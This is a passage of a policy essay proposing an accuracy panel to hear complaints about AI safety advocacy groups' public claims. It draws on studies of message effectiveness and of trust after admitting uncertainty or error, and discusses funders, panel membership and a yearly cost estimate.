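Accuracy rules that cover only facts would not affect much of this dispute. Soares could still predict that superintelligence will kill everyone, and a more cautious colleague could still lobby for annual reports. Checking can also improve a protest with little effort. After readers criticized a second claim in Elmore's announcement, that Meta's models weren't truly open source, Elmore removed it as too confusing.

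### Which messages move people

Message tests may tempt more groups to campaign on present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues, who belong to the AI safety movement, recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be", though they also explain that such stories lead people to overestimate how often the harm happens. A group that took this advice could mislead parents with a true story unless it also told them how many cases were known.

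*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a tech founder, describes a similar result from Social Change Lab, a British research group. In March 2026 the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14.

Campaigners should check this kind of advice too. The founder writes that Seismic Foundation surveys found worry about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and Scala both work at the foundation, and their paper cites the foundation as evidence that such worry was holding steady at around 60%. The two findings may come from different questions, but campaigners should find out before repeating either.

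Blunt alarm seems to change people's beliefs, even if it does less to make them act. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard event about Soares's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered them. The audience had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. But the event had the most effect on the people least able to check what they heard, which makes accuracy especially important for blunt speakers.

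None of these tests compared an accurate message with an exaggerated version of it, so they can't show whether exaggeration works. The evidence is better on what a group loses by admitting it is unsure or was wrong.

### What it costs to admit uncertainty or error

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) showed people short news-style texts containing statistics, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some readers saw only a number, some also saw a range, and others read a sentence saying the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Across four experiments with 4,249 people, the range reduced trust in the number by a small 0.15 standard deviations and trust in its source by a negligible 0.03. The vague sentence reduced trust more, by 0.55 for the number and 0.21 for the source.

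Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website. Adding a range to the unemployment rate didn't significantly change their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. The pattern also held for contested subjects. People with negative views of immigration trusted migration statistics less to begin with, but adding a range didn't affect their trust any differently from other people's.

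*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In a second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, some participants read a forecast of about 591 deaths a day in the coming week, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Ranges did not significantly reduce trust in the numbers or their source, whether the numbers described the present or the future. But admitting uncertainty never increased trust either, so campaigners shouldn't expect to gain trust by doing it.

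An AI safety group should therefore give a range when it has one. It would probably lose less trust by saying "the typical researcher who answered gave a 5% chance, and more than a third gave at least 10%" than by saying "nobody really knows." But the experiments used fairly narrow ranges, and their statistics seemed to come from neutral officials, so a campaign group that put the chance of extinction between 1% and 90% might get a worse reaction.

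Admitting an error is harder. In the study of news corrections by Freitag and colleagues, 2,862 Americans saw a mock Twitter feed containing a false story from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation. Of those who saw no correction, 63.3% believed the story, compared with 53.2% when an outsider questioned it and 19.0% when the broadcaster retracted it. Trust in the broadcaster, measured on a four-point scale, fell by 0.06 points when only the outsider questioned the story, by 0.11 when only the broadcaster retracted it, and by 0.14 to 0.17 when people saw both messages.

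These losses are small, but they give organizations a reason to stay silent about their errors. Once a critic had questioned the story, the broadcaster lost less trust by saying nothing than by retracting it, even though the retraction did far more to correct people's beliefs. A campaign group that cared only about its reputation would also stay silent. It would need another reason to admit an error, such as a ruling that will be published either way.

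How someone admits a mistake also affects how others judge them. In *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021), people read an interview with a fictional psychologist. In the first of two experiments, readers saw more integrity and goodwill, and no less expertise, in a psychologist who volunteered doubts about an old study than in one who insisted it had no weaknesses. Willingness to change had a much larger effect. When the self-critical psychologist refused to adopt new research practices, readers rated the credibility of future work at 2.9 out of 6, compared with 4.2 when the psychologist agreed to adopt some. The rating was little higher when the psychologist agreed to adopt many.

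The result suggests that a group should say in a correction what it will do differently, as GiveWell does on its list of mistakes. The result may not carry over to campaigners, because people may expect self-doubt from scientists but not from them, and because nobody had accused this psychologist of anything.

### Why a small group might stay out

Even scientists, whose profession values self-correction, often avoid it. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* gives two reasons: it takes time from new work, and scientists fear that admitting one flaw will discredit everything else they have done. Both concerns are greater for a very small group. The Midas Project had one employee and Encode had three when OpenAI subpoenaed them in 2025. A week spent answering a complaint would take up a large part of such a group's working time for the month.

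An AI company's lobbyists could also quote a ruling against a safety group at every meeting, whereas a ruling in the group's favor would probably get little attention. Other safety groups might benefit from a ruling against it too, because they compete for grants from the same few funders.

The first group to join would be the subject of every complaint. To avoid this, groups could sign a pledge that takes effect only once ten have signed. Groups that lobby would probably join before those that mainly protest, because lobbyists have to go back to the same offices and benefit from a reputation for being right. ControlAI would find it awkward to refuse, since its leaders already say that plain honesty persuades people.

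### Funders as enforcers

Funders could encourage groups to join by making membership a condition of grants. Facebook gave fact-checkers a strong reason to join their certification scheme when it required certification for paid work. No major donor set a similar condition for the INGO Accountability Charter. Much of the AI safety field's money comes from a handful of philanthropies, so two or three of them could probably bring most groups into a scheme within one round of grants.

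That much power could easily be used to punish disagreement. Leahy and Gabe blame people close to Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, for making a halt to AGI look like a fringe demand. If Coefficient Giving also enforced accuracy, a group that lost its grant after calling for a halt would reasonably wonder whether it had lost the money for its errors or its politics. A funder can discourage disagreement without threatening anyone. Some people in the field complain that researchers already adjust their work to what they think the largest funder wants.

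Funders may also have ties to the companies that advocacy groups criticize. Linch, a commenter who worked in grantmaking and planned to attend Elmore's protest, wrote that they, like most people in the same movement, probably got some of their funding indirectly from Meta. Linch saw this as a bias to correct for. A funder deciding whether "fundamentally unsafe" fairly described Meta's models would have had the same bias.

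It would be safer for funders to reward groups for taking part, regardless of how the panel rules. A grant could require a group to keep evidence for its claims, answer complaints and publish any ruling against it. The funders would pay for the panel from a common pool, several years in advance, and have no say in who sits on it. They could still stop funding a group that repeatedly refused to correct errors, but only after the panel had published its reasons.

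Groups with several funders have less to fear from losing one. Social Change Lab raised about $240,000 in a year from at least nine sources, according to *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request it posted on the grants website Manifund. The lab could probably survive the loss of one source, but a group with a single large donor could not survive losing that donor.

### Who should judge

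Whoever judges these disputes will lose some trust. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* describes two experiments in Chile with 1,472 people. Reading political fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, but it also made them trust the news less and see the media as more biased. The effect was strongest when the fact-check contradicted a claim that suited their politics. A panel on AI claims should expect supporters of the losing side to call it biased, and should include people whom each side finds hard to dismiss.

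| Possible judge | Independence | Expertise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funder's own staff | Weak, because they chose the groups and may share their aims | Good on AI and on how the groups work | Low, since the staff are already there |
| A university panel | Good, if the university takes no money from AI companies or safety funders | Strong on research, weaker on lobbying and legislation | High for each case, and probably slow |
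| A press council, with members from advocacy groups and the public | Moderate, because advocates would be judging their peers | Good on sourcing, weak on technical claims | Moderate, with a small permanent office |
| A mixed panel that includes industry critics of the groups | Good, if neither side has a majority | Broad, though it needs specialists for some cases | Moderate, with extra time for disagreements |

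The mixed panel looks best for AI claims. It could have three members: someone who takes extinction risk seriously, someone from industry who doubts it, and a chair from outside the field, such as a retired judge or an experienced fact-checker. Members could not work for the complainant or the accused group, or own shares in a company involved. If the skeptic agreed that a safety group's claim was sound, lawmakers would have more reason to believe it than if a certifier friendly to the group had approved it.

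The two partisans might disagree every time, which would leave the chair to decide every case alone. The best safeguard is to appoint people who have publicly conceded points to their opponents, as the blogger 1a3orn and two of the researchers under criticism did in the dispute over AI and bioweapons. Dissenting members should also publish their reasons, so that readers can see whether they disagreed about the evidence or only about what it implies.

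The panel could still pay a university expert for a day's advice on the hardest cases, such as those where the ruling depends on a technical paper.

### Campaigns outside the rules

Safety groups will ask why they should accept a judge when their opponents have none. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes Leading the Future, the political committee that opposes AI regulation, as a $125 million operation aligned with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. Leading the Future has no obvious reason to join an accuracy scheme. Trippenbach and colleagues compare such committees to the cryptocurrency industry's successful effort to elect friendly legislators.

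If only safety groups joined, they would have to correct their errors in public, while the committee could repeat a claim as wrong as the one about jail under SB 1047 without having to correct it. The committee could also use the groups' corrections in its ads.

This is a serious disadvantage, but a safety group still owes accurate claims to the lawmakers and donors who rely on it, whatever its opponents do. A voluntary scheme also isn't unfair in the way a law binding only one side would be. It comes closer to being unfair if funders require safety groups to join, because industry campaigns don't need those funders' money.

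The panel could reduce the imbalance by accepting any organization that campaigns on AI policy, and by letting members complain about published claims from organizations that haven't joined. It would ask the outside organization for evidence, give it as much time to reply as a member gets, and state in the ruling that the organization had never agreed to take part. The panel couldn't make Leading the Future change an ad, but reporters and lawmakers could cite the ruling. This would give small groups a reason to join, since few of them can afford to investigate a national ad campaign.

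The AI industry also funds both sides. According to the same post, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes Leading the Future. A scheme that covered small nonprofits but not Public First Action would leave out some of the safety side's most expensive campaigning, and the small groups could fairly object to that too. The panel's founders should therefore invite Public First Action early.

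No panel could do much about private lobbying. The post also reports that AI companies and their allies held more than 530 ministerial-level meetings in Britain, outnumbering every other voice by 8.7 to 1. Officials rarely publish what lobbyists tell them, including what ControlAI tells them in its briefings. Members could at least agree to keep their slides and handouts, so a lawmaker who later doubted a claim could ask the panel to review it.

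### A minimal arrangement and its yearly cost

A three-person group could start by keeping a source file that lists each factual claim it publishes, the passage that supports it, and the colleague who compared the two. It could also keep a corrections page showing the original wording, what was wrong with it, and what replaced it.

Anyone could complain to the group about a sentence it had published. If the group's reply didn't settle the matter, the complainant could go to the panel, which would publish its ruling. The group would link to the ruling from the disputed sentence.

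Staff time would be the main cost. The funding request on Manifund budgets $36,825 for six months of a lead researcher's full-time work, or $73,650 a year. That is about $40 an hour over 1,840 hours (46 weeks of 40 hours), or $50 with an assumed 25% added for payroll taxes and overhead. The workloads in the table are also assumptions, which a group should replace with its own figures.

| Item | Assumption | Calculation | Yearly cost |
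|---|---|---|---|
| Source files | 480 factual claims, 15 minutes each | 120 hours × $50 | $6,000 |
| Corrections page | 2 hours a month | 24 hours × $50 | $1,200 |
| Complaints the group settles itself | 6 complaints, 5 hours each | 30 hours × $50 | $1,500 |
| One case before the panel | 20 hours of staff time | 20 hours × $50 | $1,000 |
| Share of the panel's costs | 10 member groups pay equally | $65,000 ÷ 10 | $6,500 |
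| **Total** | 194 hours of staff time | | **$16,200** |

The $65,000 estimate for the panel assumes ten cases a year. Paying three panelists $100 an hour each, for ten hours each per case, would cost $30,000. A part-time administrator working 460 hours at $50 an hour would cost $23,000, and the remaining $12,000 would go toward insurance, a website and specialist advice.

A group with Social Change Lab's income of about $240,000 would spend just under 7% of it on the $16,200 total. If funders paid for the panel, the group would pay $9,700, or about 4% of its income. The 194 hours are 3.5% of the time three full-time employees work in a year.

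The estimate depends most on how long it takes to check a claim. Fifteen minutes is enough to compare a headline with a one-sentence statement but not to read a technical paper. If each claim took an hour on average, the source files alone would cost $24,000 and the total would rise to $34,200. A group could keep the cost down by publishing fewer technical claims or reusing ones it had already checked.

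Hostile complainants could also raise the cost. Each extra case would take $1,000 of the group's time and $3,000 of the panelists' time. With the panel's costs split among ten members, four more cases in a year would bring the group's total to $21,400 and add $1,200 to every other member's bill. This is another reason to cap the number of open cases per complainant, and funders should pay for any extra cases. Even with twice as many cases, the panel would cost $95,000 a year, less than the Future of Life Institute plans to spend on paid videos in one month.
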